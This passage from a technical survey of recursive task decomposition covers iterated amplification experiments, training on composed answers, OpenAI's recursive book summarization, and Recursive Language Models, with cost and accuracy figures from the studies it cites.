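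The amount of training data must not grow exponentially either. If the 10,000 questions had to double every round, 20 rounds would take over 31 billion workspaces and calls. Stuhlmüller left this problem out of his talk. He later suggested that people might not have to supply much data, because a decomposition works like an algorithm, and once people have shown how to split one kind of question, a program can apply the method to large existing datasets.

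Finally, errors must not build up. Suppose each round of distillation introduces an error in 0.1% of answers, and an answer is right only if both its subanswers are. About 3% of answers are then wrong after five rounds, and 64% after ten. A full tree of people who make mistakes at the same rate would do just as badly, so distillation saves the work of running the tree without reducing its errors. Checking answers could slow the buildup. Training could too, since a model that learns from many slightly noisy answers may pick up the correct rule.

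Shah guesses that imperfect distillation might require 100 times as many rounds. For a tree of depth 99, that would mean 9,900 rounds, or about 300 million workspaces and calls at the rate above. This is feasible, but extra rounds help only if they remove errors faster than they add them.

### The 2018 experiments

Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) tested the loop in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* under the name Iterated Amplification, running it continuously rather than in separate rounds. An expert answers questions with help from the current version of the main model, and a second model learns to imitate how the expert splits questions and combines answers. The second model then takes the expert's place and produces the training answers for the main model.

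The main model starts by answering at random. It first learns to answer the questions that the expert can answer without help, which lets the expert answer slightly harder ones.

The expert was a hand-written program. OpenAI, where the three worked, said in October 2018 that using a human would have introduced complications and that it planned to do so later. The program split up questions in five tasks:

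| Task | Question | Calls to the expert |
|---|---|---|
| Permutation powering | Where does an item end up after the same shuffle of 64 items is repeated up to 63 times? | 7,000 |
| Sequential assignments | What is the value of one variable, given 64 definitions that refer to each other? | 6,000 |
| Union find | What is the label of the group that contains a given point? | 20,000 |
| Shortest path | How many steps separate two points in a network with 64 points and 128 one-way links? | 24,000 |
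| Wildcard search | What do the values of all six-digit binary strings that match a pattern add up to? | 10,000 |

Producing one training answer took 3 to 10 calls to the main model and as many to the imitator. The researchers trained on each answer about ten times, so producing the answers took about as much computation as learning from them.

They compared amplification with ordinary supervised learning, in which the model gets the true answer to every training question. Amplification learned all five tasks, using about twice as much computation per question as supervised learning and, at worst, modestly more training steps. The supervised models needed tens of millions of examples, far more than a human expert could supply, while amplification needed at most 24,000 calls to the expert, at least several hundred times fewer.

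This comparison shows how much expert work the loop can save when splitting a question is easy. Christiano and colleagues expected realistic tasks to require many more decompositions, since the imitator might have to be a good language model. The program also had access to correct basic facts, such as whether a link connects two points. The researchers chose training questions that would also cover the subquestions, and developers would have to do the same for a realistic task.

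In the shortest-path task, the expert looks for the first step from one point to another by asking the model that same question. The expert then gets a second candidate, either by asking again or by picking a random neighbor, and keeps whichever seems closer to the destination. This decomposition could never run as an ordinary tree, because people following it would pass on the same question forever, like Hugh and his copies. In the training loop, the model answers with its current guess, which ends the recursion, and each comparison can improve the next guess.

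### Permutation powering with and without distillation

Suppose we want to know where item 5 ends up after 63 repetitions of a shuffle. The expert can look up where one shuffle sends any item. It asks where item 5 is after 31 repetitions, asks where the item in that position goes after another 31, and then looks up one more shuffle. It splits 31 repetitions into 15, 15 and 1 in the same way, and so on down to 3, which takes three look-ups.

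Without distillation, the tree has 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 = 31 workspaces and 63 look-ups. Memoization may not help, because the subquestions usually start from different items. At one call per workspace, the 7,000 calls to the expert would cover only about 225 such questions.

With distillation, the model first learns to handle 2 or 3 repetitions, which the expert can do by look-up alone. It then learns 4 to 7, 8 to 15, 16 to 31 and finally 32 to 63. By the last stage, the expert needs only two answers from the model and one look-up. After training, the model answers the original question in a single call. Allowing up to 127 repetitions would increase the full tree to 63 workspaces but add only one stage of training.

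The model learned the five stages in this order. It was always less accurate than the expert working with its help, because it learned from the expert's answers. At each stage, the expert's answers were slightly less accurate than the model's answers one stage below, because each expert answer needed several of those to be right.

The experiment is now mainly of historical interest. The models were small and trained from scratch, a program supplied every decomposition, and the trees that distillation replaced in this task had at most 31 workspaces.

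### Training on composed answers in 2026

*Compositional Self-Improvement* (Shin, Chen et al., 2026) is the closest recent test. A model answers the parts of a problem, a fixed rule usually combines those answers, and the model then trains on the combined answer as its answer to the whole problem. The researchers supply the decompositions. The problems get longer over 3 to 12 rounds.

In one task, a model had to find a route through a chain of rooms. It started with 99.4% accuracy on one room and 0% on longer chains. It stayed at 0% on every longer chain when trained on its own direct answers, but averaged 81% on chains of 2 to 13 rooms when trained on routes composed from single rooms. Language models made similar progress in writing Bash pipelines, which are chains of text-processing commands. After three rounds, they correctly wrote 83% to 94% of pipelines with two to six commands, compared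 with at most 11% after training on direct answers.

Shin and colleagues also tried skipping the training and giving the starting model the decomposition at test time, which amounts to running the tree. This directly measures how faithful the distillation was:

| Hardest problems in each task | Calls to run the tree | Starting model, one call | Starting model, running the tree | Trained model, one call |
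|---|---|---|---|---|
| Route through 13 rooms | 13 | 0% | 76.5% | 47.0% |
| Pipeline of six commands | 6 | 0.6% | 92.9% | 82.6% |
| Question that combines four facts (9-billion-parameter model) | 4 | 38.3% | 43.9% | 51.5% |
| Sum of two 23-digit numbers | 4 to 7 | 0% | 4.0% | 80.0% |

Training reduced the number of calls for the routes from 13 to one but lowered accuracy by almost 30 percentage points. Accuracy fell by about 10 points for pipelines.

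Addition had the opposite result because its composition rule is flawed. The rule splits the numbers into blocks and joins the blocks' sums, which fails whenever a digit carries from one block to the next. The researchers removed these cases from the training data, but the trained model still learned to handle them, probably because it had seen carries within blocks. When they left these cases in, the share of correct training answers fell from 38% in the first round to 3% in the last, and the model averaged only 34% accuracy on sums of 8 to 23 digits.

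Filtering can't supply answers that the rule never produces. In a third task, the model had to find the longest run of repeated digits in a string, and the rule took the longer of the runs found in the two halves. The rule therefore could not return a longer run that crossed the middle. When such a run was three digits longer than the longest run in either half, accuracy was close to zero.

Errors built up more slowly than they would if single-room accuracy were multiplied across rooms. In a separate comparison of starting models, the best one got 99.4% of single rooms right, and 4.7% of its composed routes for 13 rooms were wrong, compared with 7.5% by multiplication. For a model that started at 79.9% accuracy, 77% of those routes were wrong, compared with 95% by multiplication. This weaker model ended with an average accuracy of 19% on 2 to 13 rooms, so a modest difference in starting accuracy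 determined whether the loop was useful.

The amount of training data stayed manageable. The planned schedule was 15,000 new composed routes per chain length in each round, or 1.17 million over 12 rounds. The total grows roughly with the square of the number of rounds.

However, the problems grew slowly, by one room per round. An ideal loop that doubled the length each round would have reached 4,096 rooms after 12 rounds, instead of 13 rooms. The study therefore supports training on composed answers but doesn't test whether a few rounds can replace an exponentially large tree.

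Training on composed answers can also prepare a model for reinforcement learning, which rewards correct final answers. On chains of five string operations, a model trained with reinforcement learning alone never produced a correct answer, so there was nothing to reward. When brief training on composed answers came first, the model reached 19% accuracy in a single call, even though only 77% of those composed answers were correct. But the starting model solved 77% of the test problems when it ran the tree, so the single call still lacked most of the tree's ability.

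### Whether the gains continue

The longest successful runs use simple tasks and no decomposition. In *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges* (2025), Lee, Schwarzschild and colleagues had a model label problems slightly harder than those it had learned, then trained it on these labels. After about 100 rounds, a model that had started with strings of up to 10 digits could copy strings of over 120.

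For ordinary addition, the same procedure broke down within ten rounds as wrong answers led to more wrong answers, which Lee and colleagues call an "error avalanche". Discarding suspiciously short answers kept accuracy above 98% for sums of up to 70 digits over 60 rounds. On multiplication, keeping only answers that at least four of five models agreed on raised the share of correct labels for one problem size from 31% to 93%. Training tolerated more errors in later rounds than in early ones.

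On copying and reversed-digit addition, the models could handle a larger increase in length with each round, so the researchers could add several new lengths at once. Length therefore grew faster than linearly, as the amplification loop requires. But the researchers chose the new lengths by checking accuracy against true answers, which developers wouldn't have for problems that nobody can solve.

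Shin and colleagues couldn't reproduce the long addition runs with direct self-training when they started from a weaker model, trained on 3 to 7 digits. Even with the length filter, it got no further than nine digits in 16 rounds. With composed answers, the same starting model reached 23 digits in eight rounds and was at least 97% accurate at every length. Decomposition seems to help most when a model can't yet generalize to the next harder problem by itself.

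On more varied tasks, repeated training usually levels off after one to three rounds. In *Ask to Distill* (2026), a small model learned programming from a larger one. The first round raised its accuracy from 29.0% to 40.5%, and the next two added 0.4 points in total. The teacher never changed, whereas in amplification it should improve every round, but methods that train a model on its own reasoning also level off. In *EvoCoT* (2025), one model's average score rose from 63.6 to 66.7 in two rounds and didn't improve in the third, while a weaker model got worse after its first round. Over five rounds on medical questions, two older methods in *Better, Faster* (2026) improved and then declined. A new method that collected harder examples kept improving, but by less each time.

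*Progress-Aware Distillation for Mitigating Stagnation in Small Language Model Agents* (2026) reports mathematics scores of 58.6%, 61.2%, 62.1% and 61.0% over four rounds, while the total cost grew roughly in proportion to the number of rounds. The last two rounds therefore roughly doubled the total cost, but the final score was no higher than the score after the second round.

Gains can also depend on luck. In *The Frontier Must Grow* (2026), models wrote their own training tasks, and a code interpreter supplied the correct answers. Three models each gave between 31 and 38 correct answers out of 889 in the first generation, and between 59 and 83 in the third. In a repeat with four new models under a stricter test, only one improved significantly in every generation.

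The company Deep Cogito has applied the idea to four much larger models, with 70 to 671 billion parameters. *Cogito v2 Preview* (2025) attributes their performance to "Iterated Distillation and Amplification", which the company describes as teaching a model to internalize its reasoning so that it doesn't have to search as long for each answer. This resembles the distillation half of the loop, but it isn't evidence that a model can replace a growing tree of separate subtasks.

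Even steady gains don't necessarily mean that a model can solve problems it couldn't solve before. *Teacher-Free Self-Training Amplifies but Does Not Compound* (2026) tested this with a small string-processing language whose interpreter could check every answer. Training on verified answers helped in each round, but in every run the original model overtook the trained one when both had enough attempts per problem. Training mostly reduced the number of attempts needed to find a correct answer. Shin and colleagues' results on routes and pipelines fit this pattern. The starting model could already solve most of these problems by running the tree, and training let it answer with less computation but less accurately.

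## Recursive summaries of whole books

In the 2018 experiments, a program split up small puzzles. In 2021, a team at OpenAI that included Wu, Ouyang and Christiano applied recursive decomposition to entire novels. For *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, they trained versions of the language model GPT-3 to summarize short passages, then groups of those summaries, and so on until one summary covered the book. They also timed people doing the same work, so we can estimate how much human labor a whole tree of summaries would take.

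### About 225 calls per book

GPT-3 could take in only 2,048 tokens at a time, or roughly 1,500 words. A fixed program therefore cut each book into passages, preferably at chapter or paragraph breaks. No person or model had to find the decomposition. An average book gave a tree of depth 3:

| Level | What each call summarizes | Calls |
|---|---|---|
| Bottom | About 600 tokens of the book | 200 |
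| Second | 10 to 13 summaries from the bottom level | 20 |
| Third | Up to 8 summaries from the second level | about 3 |
| Top | The remaining summaries | 1 |

Wu and colleagues give the first two counts, and the third comes from dividing 20 by 8. The total is 224 calls, nine tenths of them at the bottom level. Distilling the procedure into a single model would therefore save little computation, because that model would still have to read the whole book.

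For a much longer book, the same rules give:

| Length of book | Calls | Depth |
|---|---|---|
| 120,000 tokens | 224 | 3 |
| 1.2 million tokens | 2,230 | 4 |
| 12 million tokens | 22,287 | 5 |

The number of calls grows in proportion to the book's length because the upper levels add so few. Every 10 passages need one call on the second level, every 80 need one on the third, and every 640 need one on the fourth. The total is about 1.11 calls per passage however long the book is, compared with about 2 when workers split a text into halves. The number of levels grows only with the logarithm of length, since a book eight times as long needs just one more level.

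The calls weren't fully isolated, because each also received earlier summaries from its own level, as many as would fit, as context for the story so far. If every call fills its 2,048 tokens, the tree processes about 459,000 tokens, almost four times the length of the book. The calls at the bottom also have to run in order because each needs the summaries before it, so elapsed time grows with the length of the book.

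### The same tree with human workers

The labelers, people whom OpenAI paid by the hour, took over 12 hours on average to read a book and over an hour more to summarize it. For a bottom-level passage, they needed about 2.5 minutes to read and 4 minutes to write. Wu and colleagues also say that written summaries generally took 10 to 15 minutes in total, without making clear whether this includes the bottom level. That leaves two estimates for a tree done entirely by people:

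| Time per workspace | Bottom level | Upper levels | Total | Overhead factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.5 minutes at the bottom, 10 to 15 above | 22 h | 4 to 6 h | 26 to 28 h | about 2 |
| 10 to 15 minutes everywhere | 33 to 50 h | 4 to 6 h | 37 to 56 h | about 3 to 4 |

Nobody ran such a tree, so these totals are only calculated from average timings. The higher estimate is probably more accurate for isolated workers. Labelers usually did the opening passages of a book in one sitting, so they already knew the story. Someone new to the book would have to read up to 1,300 tokens of earlier summaries, more than twice the length of the passage. At the labelers' reading speed, this would take over 5 minutes and raise the time per passage to about 12 minutes.

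Even a factor of 4 is far below the 12 estimated for Ought's reading questions. Workers on a book don't have to invent subquestions, and they have several minutes per workspace instead of 90 seconds. Much of the extra labor is writing. At 4 minutes each, the 200 bottom-level summaries take 13 hours to write, about as long as one person would take to read and summarize the whole book.

The factor should also stay roughly constant for longer books, because the times for one reader and for the tree both grow in proportion to length. But nobody has measured the factor at several lengths, as is also the case for Ought's reading questions.

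### Labeling a sample of the nodes

Wu and colleagues considered human-built trees "prohibitively expensive". They had models build the trees and paid people only to label individual nodes:

1. The best current model summarizes the book from the bottom up, as far as necessary.
2. The researchers sample one node from the tree.
3. A labeler writes a summary of that node's input, or chooses the better of two model summaries.
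4. The researchers train the model on these labels and repeat.

Each label took at most about 15 minutes, while reading and summarizing a whole book took 13 hours, over 50 times as long. When labelers compared three summaries of the same passage, each comparison took 1.8 minutes.

The researchers estimated that people could have summarized at most 2,000 whole books in the time needed for 100,000 labels. That time is at most 26,000 hours, enough for people alone to complete between 460 and 1,000 summary trees. Once the model is trained, summarizing another book takes no human labor.

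The labels didn't have to cover the whole tree either. A model trained only on the first subtree, which consists of the first node at the second level and the 10 to 13 passages below it, did about as well on whole books as one trained on nodes from the full tree. This is plausible because the task is nearly the same at every node, which is to summarize some text given what came before. If this result holds in general, a larger tree doesn't need more human labels.

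However, the tie is partly because training on the full tree went badly. The last large model trained this way was noticeably worse than the one before it, and Wu and colleagues had no good explanation. One problem was that nodes near the top received poor summaries as input, and labelers agreed with each other less when the input was less coherent. In a deeper tree, human feedback might therefore be least reliable at the top, where the final answer is written.

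### Errors and lost themes

Two labelers read each of 40 popular books from 2020 and rated summaries of it from 1 to 7. Over 15% of the best model's summaries got a 5, and just over 5% got a 6, which OpenAI's *Summarizing books with human feedback* (2021) describes as similar to the average human-written summary. On average, the model's summaries were still significantly worse than human ones.

Ratings for whole books were also lower than ratings for the individual tasks at any level. Labelers rated each node's summary only against its direct input, which saved labeling time but meant that a good summary of a wrong summary could get a high rating. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, a man asks for the heroine's hand. The chapter makes clear that he wants to dance, but the model had only the passage and wrote that he asked for her hand in marriage. The calls above it have no access to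 the original text, so they can't correct the mistake.

Important material can also disappear even when no single call's output has an obvious mistake. The final summary has at most 384 tokens, about 1/300 of the book's length, and a detail has to survive four rounds of selection to reach it. Each sign of growing resentment between two characters may be too minor for a passage summary, even if resentment is a main theme of the book. One summary of Barack Obama's memoir *A Promised Land* never mentioned his presidency. Changing only where a book was divided into passages produced noticeably different summaries.

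Wu and colleagues suggest letting labelers and models consult the original text when a summary seems confusing. This would add work at each node, and GPT-3's short context left little room for the extra text. Another option is a chain, in which a model reads the passages in order and updates a single summary as it goes. *BooookScore* (2023) found that this preserved more detail than recursive merging but gave less coherent summaries.

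### When the question changes

A general summary may leave out details needed to answer a later question. Wu and colleagues therefore added the question to every call in the tree so that each summary would keep the relevant details. In a sample of 100 questions, the final text contained a correct answer to 29, compared with 10 for ordinary summaries.

But this meant rerunning the whole tree for every question, which takes 6,720 calls for 30 questions about a book. Building one general tree and using its summary to answer all 30 questions takes 254 calls, but in this sample, this method would have lost about two thirds of the correct answers.

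Later systems keep the whole tree and search it. *Indexing Long Documents for LLM-Based Analysis* (2026) describes an index with general summaries at the top and detailed page summaries at the bottom. A model builds the index once, and it can be used for every later question.

Whether the summaries are worth their cost depends on the questions. Luo, Jian and colleagues (2025), in *DTCRS*, found that summaries help with questions that draw on many parts of a document, but don't help, and may hurt, when the answer is a short extract or a plain yes or no. *Tree Navigation Without LLM Summaries* (2026) estimates that one common kind of summary tree takes about 11 calls per document, which costs roughly $60,000 for a million documents. On a test set of 20 documents, a search tree without model-written summaries did at least as well.

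### One long call instead

Many current models can take in an entire novel in one call. In *The Token Tax of Epistemic Accuracy* (2026), a question with about 248,000 tokens of documents cost 19 cents on gpt-5.4-mini and 5 cents on the smaller gpt-5.4-nano. At those rates, a novel of 120,000 tokens would cost about 9 cents on mini and 2.4 cents on nano.

The tree needs many more calls but not many more tokens. Without the earlier summaries as context, OpenAI's tree would read about 150,000 tokens for the same novel. It would also write up to 31,000 tokens of summaries, and providers usually charge more for output. Larger passages reduce both figures. *Context-Aware Hierarchical Merging for Long Document Summarization* (Ou and Lapata, 2025) used passages of 8,000 tokens. Its books averaged 133,000 tokens, which makes 17 passages and probably about 20 calls per book. At these prices, the choice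 between a tree and a single call depends mostly on quality.

In 2025, recursive methods still did better. Kim and Kim (2025), in *NexusSum*, had a model turn dialogue into ordinary prose, summarize the text in pieces and then repeatedly shorten the result. Their score measures similarity to a reference summary, while the score from Ou and Lapata measures how many facts a summary shares with an expert's:

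| Study | Model | Texts | Average length in tokens | One call | Recursive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ou and Lapata | Llama 3.1 70B | 194 books | 133,000 | 35.2 | 42.2 |
| Kim and Kim | Mistral Large | 17 novels | 159,000 | 46.4 | 70.7 |
| Kim and Kim | Mistral Large | 50 film scripts | 40,000 | 54.8 | 65.7 |

The comparisons on books are biased toward the recursive methods because many of the books didn't fit into one call. Ou and Lapata truncated them at 128,000 tokens, and Kim and Kim took their single-call results from earlier papers that had the same problem. The film scripts are a fairer test. The gap there was 11 points, compared with 24 on books, and part of that smaller gap came from rewriting the dialogue and controlling the length.

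Recursive summaries also weren't more accurate. Ou and Lapata checked the claims in summaries of one book by hand and found 60% correct for the single call and 59% for plain recursive merging. Giving the merging calls relevant sentences from the book raised this to 73%, but judging by the percentages, each summary had only about 22 claims, so the improvement is three claims.

*When Does Divide and Conquer Work for Long Context LLM?* (Xu, Zhu et al., 2025) explains when splitting a long input should help. A single call gets less reliable as its input grows. Splitting avoids this but loses connections between pieces, and the merging step can introduce errors. If the single call's losses grow faster than linearly with length, while the losses per piece stay bounded, splitting must do better beyond some length.

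They tested this on inputs of 128,000 tokens. Splitting improved the summaries, and pieces of 4,000 to 16,000 tokens worked best. Splitting did badly at identifying an unnamed character in a script, because the clues were spread across the whole text. *ChunkRank* (2026) found a similar pattern with Claude Haiku 4.5. On questions that required combining facts, the model got 55% right in a single call and 35% when it read the text in pieces. There was no significant difference on simpler questions.

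Xu and colleagues used models from 2024, such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.1. With better models, splitting should start to win only on longer texts. In *Attention Flows*, Hicke, Hamilton and colleagues (2026) had nine models summarize 150 novels averaging 147,000 tokens, and matched each summary sentence to the chapters it described. GPT 5.4's summaries skipped 17% of chapters and Gemini 3.1 Pro's skipped 24%, compared with 22% for human-written summaries on Wikipedia. The models' averages include runs in which they got only the title and author, which generally led to more skipped chapters. The strongest models therefore seem to cover an average novel in one call about as completely as people do, although most models gave too much weight to the ending.

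Length still causes problems, however. *Gavel* (Dou, Mamut and Xu, 2026) tested 12 leading models on legal cases, many over 100,000 tokens long. The models left out important facts more often than they made facts up, and did worse on longer cases. In *Large Language Models and Book Summarization* (2026), models usually wrote better summaries with the full text than from memory, but for a few books, including *Ulysses* and *The Count of Monte Cristo*, the summaries from memory were often better. Neither these two studies nor Hicke and colleagues compared single-call summaries with recursive ones, so it isn't clear how long a text has to be before a tree is worthwhile with current models.

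### Checking the result

A single call produces none of the intermediate summaries that let people supervise OpenAI's model quickly. In a tree, someone who doubts a claim can trace it down to the original passage. For an average book, this means reading the inputs of four calls, or at most about 5,000 tokens, which takes about 20 minutes at the labelers' speed instead of 12 hours. Ou and Lapata cite a cost of $200 to $250 per book for checking summaries by hand, which takes 10 hours, not counting the time to read the book. Generating the summary costs only a few cents, so if people have to check the result, a tree could be cheaper overall even if it takes more calls.

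People can trace what a summary contains, but to find what is missing, someone has to go back to the source. Dou and colleagues built a model-based agent that searches legal documents for a checklist of important facts, using at least 36% fewer tokens than methods that read everything. Legal cases suit this approach because they have standard items such as filing dates and settlements, whereas for a novel someone would first have to decide what belongs on the list.

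## Recursive Language Models on long inputs

*Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) lets the model choose which parts of the input to read, whereas OpenAI's program sent it every passage of a book regardless of what the reader wanted to know. The system keeps the input outside the model's context, as a variable in a programming environment. The model starts with the question and a short description of the input, such as its length. It writes code, sees a shortened printout of the result, and repeats this until it has an answer.

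The code can search the input, cut it into pieces and call a model on any piece (a sub-call). Earlier agents had to write out each request to another model, but a three-line loop can start a thousand sub-calls. At depth 0 the model can only run code, at depth 1 it can also make ordinary model calls, and at greater depths the models it calls get their own programming environments. According to *Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers* (2026), the coding tools Claude Code and Codex have since adopted sub-calls from code.

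### One run, call by call

In one published run, the input was 1,000 documents with a total of 8.3 million tokens. The question described a town festival named after a vegetable stew and asked who had won its beauty pageant in a certain year. GPT-5 wrote the code, and the cheaper GPT-5-mini answered the sub-calls:

1. GPT-5 guessed which stew and region the question meant. It wrote code to search all the documents for those names and for phrases such as "beauty pageant", and to print the text around each match. This took one call.
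2. One excerpt looked promising, so GPT-5 wrote code that sent the whole article to GPT-5-mini, which found a likely winner. This took two calls, one for each model.
3. GPT-5 had GPT-5-mini check the year and the winner against the article, then extract the first and last name from the reply. This took three calls.

The run therefore took six calls, or seven if GPT-5 used a separate turn to give the answer, and cost 7.9 cents. At the prices Zhang and colleagues cite, having GPT-5-mini read all the documents would have cost about $2.08, or 26 times as much. The saving was possible because the answer was in a single article that contained predictable words.

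Searching for keywords doesn't help when the answer depends on every line. In another run, the input was 3,182 quiz questions, and the task was to say whether more of them asked for a description or for a number. Qwen3-Coder, an open model, wrote a function that made one sub-call per question. Batches of five would have needed 637 sub-calls, and batches of 100 only 32. With all three methods, the number of calls grows in proportion to the input, but the first makes about 100 times as many as the last. GPT-5 generally made about ten sub-calls on such tasks, while Qwen3-Coder averaged about 500 even in the runs it got right. Zhang and colleagues had already added a warning to Qwen3-Coder's instructions, because without it the model made thousands of sub-calls for basic tasks.

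### Tasks that grow at different rates

To vary difficulty, Zhang and colleagues chose three tasks whose work grows differently with the length of the input:

- **Constant:** find one phrase or number hidden in unrelated text (S-NIAH). There is only one thing to find, however long the text.
- **Linear:** classify nearly every quiz question in a list by meaning and compare the totals (OOLONG).
- **Quadratic:** list every pair of users in such a list who meet some condition, for example that both have asked about a place or a number (OOLONG-Pairs).

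*Recursive Language Models* tested GPT-5, both called directly and run as a recursive model of depth 1, on inputs from 8,192 to about a million tokens. GPT-5 can take in only 272,000 tokens. Direct calls got worse as inputs grew, and the decline began at shorter lengths on the task where the work grows with the square of the input length. The recursive version declined more slowly and did better than direct calls at every length above 16,384 tokens. Its cost rose faster on the harder tasks but stayed within the same order of magnitude as a direct call's.

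A larger comparison fixed the lengths of the linear and quadratic tasks and added two others. One asks about code repositories (CodeQA), and the other is a set of research questions like the one about the festival (BrowseComp-Plus). Each cell gives the score out of 100 and the average cost with GPT-5:

| Task | Input tokens | Direct call | Depth 0 | Depth 1 | Depth 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeQA | 23,000 to 4.2 million | 24.0, $0.13 | 58.0, $0.18 | 62.0, $0.11 | 58.0, $0.15 |
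| BrowseComp-Plus | 6 to 11 million | 0, too long | 88.0, $0.44 | 91.3, $0.99 | 92.0, $0.51 |
| OOLONG | 131,000 | 44.0, $0.14 | 36.0, $0.37 | 56.0, $0.43 | 58.0, $0.51 |
| OOLONG-Pairs | 32,000 | 0.1, $0.16 | 43.9, $0.69 | 58.0, $0.33 | 76.0, $0.39 |

At depth 1, the recursive model cost about three times as much as a direct call on the linear task and twice as much on the quadratic one. These ratios somewhat understate its relative cost, since its sub-calls went to a cheaper model. The quadratic task had only 20 questions, so the steady improvement with depth could be partly due to chance.

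The cost of recursive runs varies widely. Across all tasks, the median recursive run was cheaper than the median direct call, but a few runs in which the model struggled to find an answer pushed the average above it. Zhang and colleagues don't list the most expensive runs, but the mean and standard deviation give a lower bound on the highest cost. On the 50 linear tasks, costs at depth 2 averaged $1.10 with a standard deviation of $3.25. Costs can't be negative, so at least one run must have cost more than $10, over 70 times the average direct call. At depth 1, the same calculation shows that at least one run cost more than $2, about 15 times the average direct call.

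### Comparing every pair

Comparing every pair among 1,000 items takes 1,000 × 999 / 2 = 499,500 comparisons. At a tenth of a cent per call, one call per comparison would cost about $500, and doubling the number of items would quadruple the bill.

The tasks in OOLONG-Pairs don't need this many calls. Whether a user has asked about a place depends only on that user, so a model can label each quiz question once and leave the pairing to code. In one run, Qwen3-Coder labeled 787 quiz questions in eight batches. Its code then combined the 131 users who qualified into 8,515 pairs in about two milliseconds. The language model's work therefore grows only linearly with the input, even though the list of pairs grows quadratically.

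Some comparisons, such as checking whether two witness statements contradict each other, require both items to be in the same call. Batching still reduces the number of calls. We can divide 1,000 statements into 20 groups of 50 and give each call two of the groups. There are 190 ways to choose two groups, so 190 calls cover every pair of statements, including pairs within a group.

| Method | Calls for 1,000 items | Calls for 2,000 items |
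|---|---|---|
| One call per pair | 499,500 | 1,999,000 |
| One call per two groups of 50 | 190 | 780 |
| One call per item, then code | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| One call per 100 items, then code | 10 | 20 |

Batching reduces the number of calls by a factor of about 2,600, but the number of calls still roughly quadruples when the number of items doubles. The model also has to check 4,950 pairs at once in each call, and may miss some. If only statements about the same event can contradict each other, it is better to sort them by event first. With 100 events and ten statements about each, 100 calls would be enough for the comparisons, each covering only 45 pairs.

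A model can find a cheap method and still use it badly. In a run that cost $1.12, Qwen3-Coder had its list of 8,515 pairs early on but relabeled the questions several times. It then wrote out a new answer, which was wrong, instead of returning the stored list.

### When sub-calls make things worse

On CodeQA, Qwen3-Coder did best without sub-calls (depth 0), scoring 66 at an average cost of $0.18. It scored 56 at depth 1 for $0.92 and 44 at depth 3 for $1.65. Each question depends on a fixed number of files, which code can often find without sub-calls. Qwen3-Coder also made many syntax errors, and at greater depths its helpers wrote faulty code too.

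Wang (2026), in *Think, But Don't Overthink*, repeated two of the experiments with other open models and found a similar problem on the simplest task. DeepSeek v3.2 found the hidden phrase every time in a direct call:

| DeepSeek v3.2 on S-NIAH | Accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Direct call | 100% | 3.6 s |
| Depth 1 | 85% | 89.3 s |
| Depth 2 | 70% | 344.5 s |

In one depth-2 run, the model was asked to find "special magic numbers" in the text but instead listed the magic numbers of nuclear physics. On the linear task, Kimi K2's score fell from 86.6% in a direct call to 60% at depth 1 and 55% at depth 2. DeepSeek's score rose from 0% in a direct call to 42.1% at depth 1, but the direct score was 0% only because it answered in the wrong format.

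Wang describes the growth in time as exponential, which is hard to establish from two depths. DeepSeek's token use on the simple task fell from 25,200 at depth 1 to 20,100 at depth 2, so the extra time didn't come from more text. Each condition had only 20 questions and one run. Still, the results suggest that sub-calls are a waste on tasks a model can already do in one call.

The original system also doesn't require a helper's input to be smaller than its parent's, so a run may never end. *The Y-Combinator for LLMs* (2026) fixes the structure in advance and requires each call to pass on smaller pieces. Halving a million-token input until the pieces have about 32,000 tokens takes five levels and 32 calls at the bottom. The cost is then known before the run starts, but the model can no longer skip irrelevant parts of the input.

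Models also don't always find a good way to split a problem. Zhang and colleagues tested GPT-5.2 on LongCoT-mini, a set of long reasoning problems made of linked subproblems. Recursion raised its overall score from 38.7% to 50.6% but lowered its score on the mathematics problems from 26.0% to 5.6%. They then told the model how to map out the subproblems, send each to a helper, and check and store the answers. With these instructions it scored 65.6% overall and 32.0% on mathematics.

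### A small context can still mean a lot of work

The theory in *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* separates three quantities:

- **Active context length** is the largest number of tokens that the model has in view at any step.
- **Recursion depth** is the largest number of calls that are open at once, counting the root. A model that never calls itself has a recursion depth of 1 in this theory, and a depth of 0 in the tables above.
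- **Total tokens** are all the tokens that the model generates, in every call.

The main theorem concerns the first. For an input of length n and any limit S(n) that is at least n,

TIME(2^O(S(n))) ⊆ RM(O(S(n)), ∞, ∞)

The left side contains every problem a computer can solve in 2^O(S(n)) steps. The right side contains the problems recursive models can solve with an active context of O(S(n)). The two infinity signs mean that recursion depth and total tokens have no limit. A recursive model can therefore carry out a computation exponentially longer than its context. Without recursion, the model would need an exponentially longer context to solve the same problems.

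One proof works much like Hubinger's strategy for reaching EXP with weak HCH, in which every question stays short because it specifies only a step and a position.

The theorem doesn't shorten the computation. Suppose a model runs a full binary tree of depth 20, one call at a time, and each call generates 100 tokens. The active context is about 100 tokens. At most 21 calls are open at once, so the system has to store about 2,100 tokens. But the tree has 2,097,151 calls, which generate about 210 million tokens in total. One more level would add about 100 tokens to storage and roughly double the number of tokens generated.

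Some problems the theorem covers may also need exponential recursion depth. The basic model has no memoization, so it can solve the same subproblem many times.

In an experiment on 4 × 4 Go, a small model had to reproduce a solver's search for whether the player to move could force a win. Its longest active context was 54 tokens, compared with 16,356 for a model that wrote the whole search into one context. The total length of the search still grew rapidly with the size of the problem. A shorter context reduces the computation per token, because the model has fewer earlier tokens to process, but the search needs about the same number of tokens either way.

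In the theory, every call must also fit any input it reads into its active context. Zhang and colleagues' system avoids this when code can locate the right passage, but if the answer depends on every line, the sub-calls together still have to read them all.

### Training models to recurse

The models in the main experiments had no special training for recursion. Zhang and colleagues also trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, on 1,000 example runs by the much larger Qwen3-Coder. They trained it only to direct a run, since answering a sub-call is much like answering any other request. Its scores rose by a median of 28%, and it worked more than three times as fast because it made fewer mistakes.

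Training can also prepare a model for larger trees than it has seen. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* compares two small models trained on the same worked solutions to arithmetic expressions. One saw the whole solution so far, and the other saw only the current subproblem. Both were almost perfect on solutions up to the maximum training length of 595 tokens, but they differed sharply on longer ones:

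| Length relative to the training maximum | Sees only the subproblem | Sees the whole solution |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 1 times | 99.6% | 99.6% |
| 1.25 to 1.5 times | 99.3% | 24.5% |
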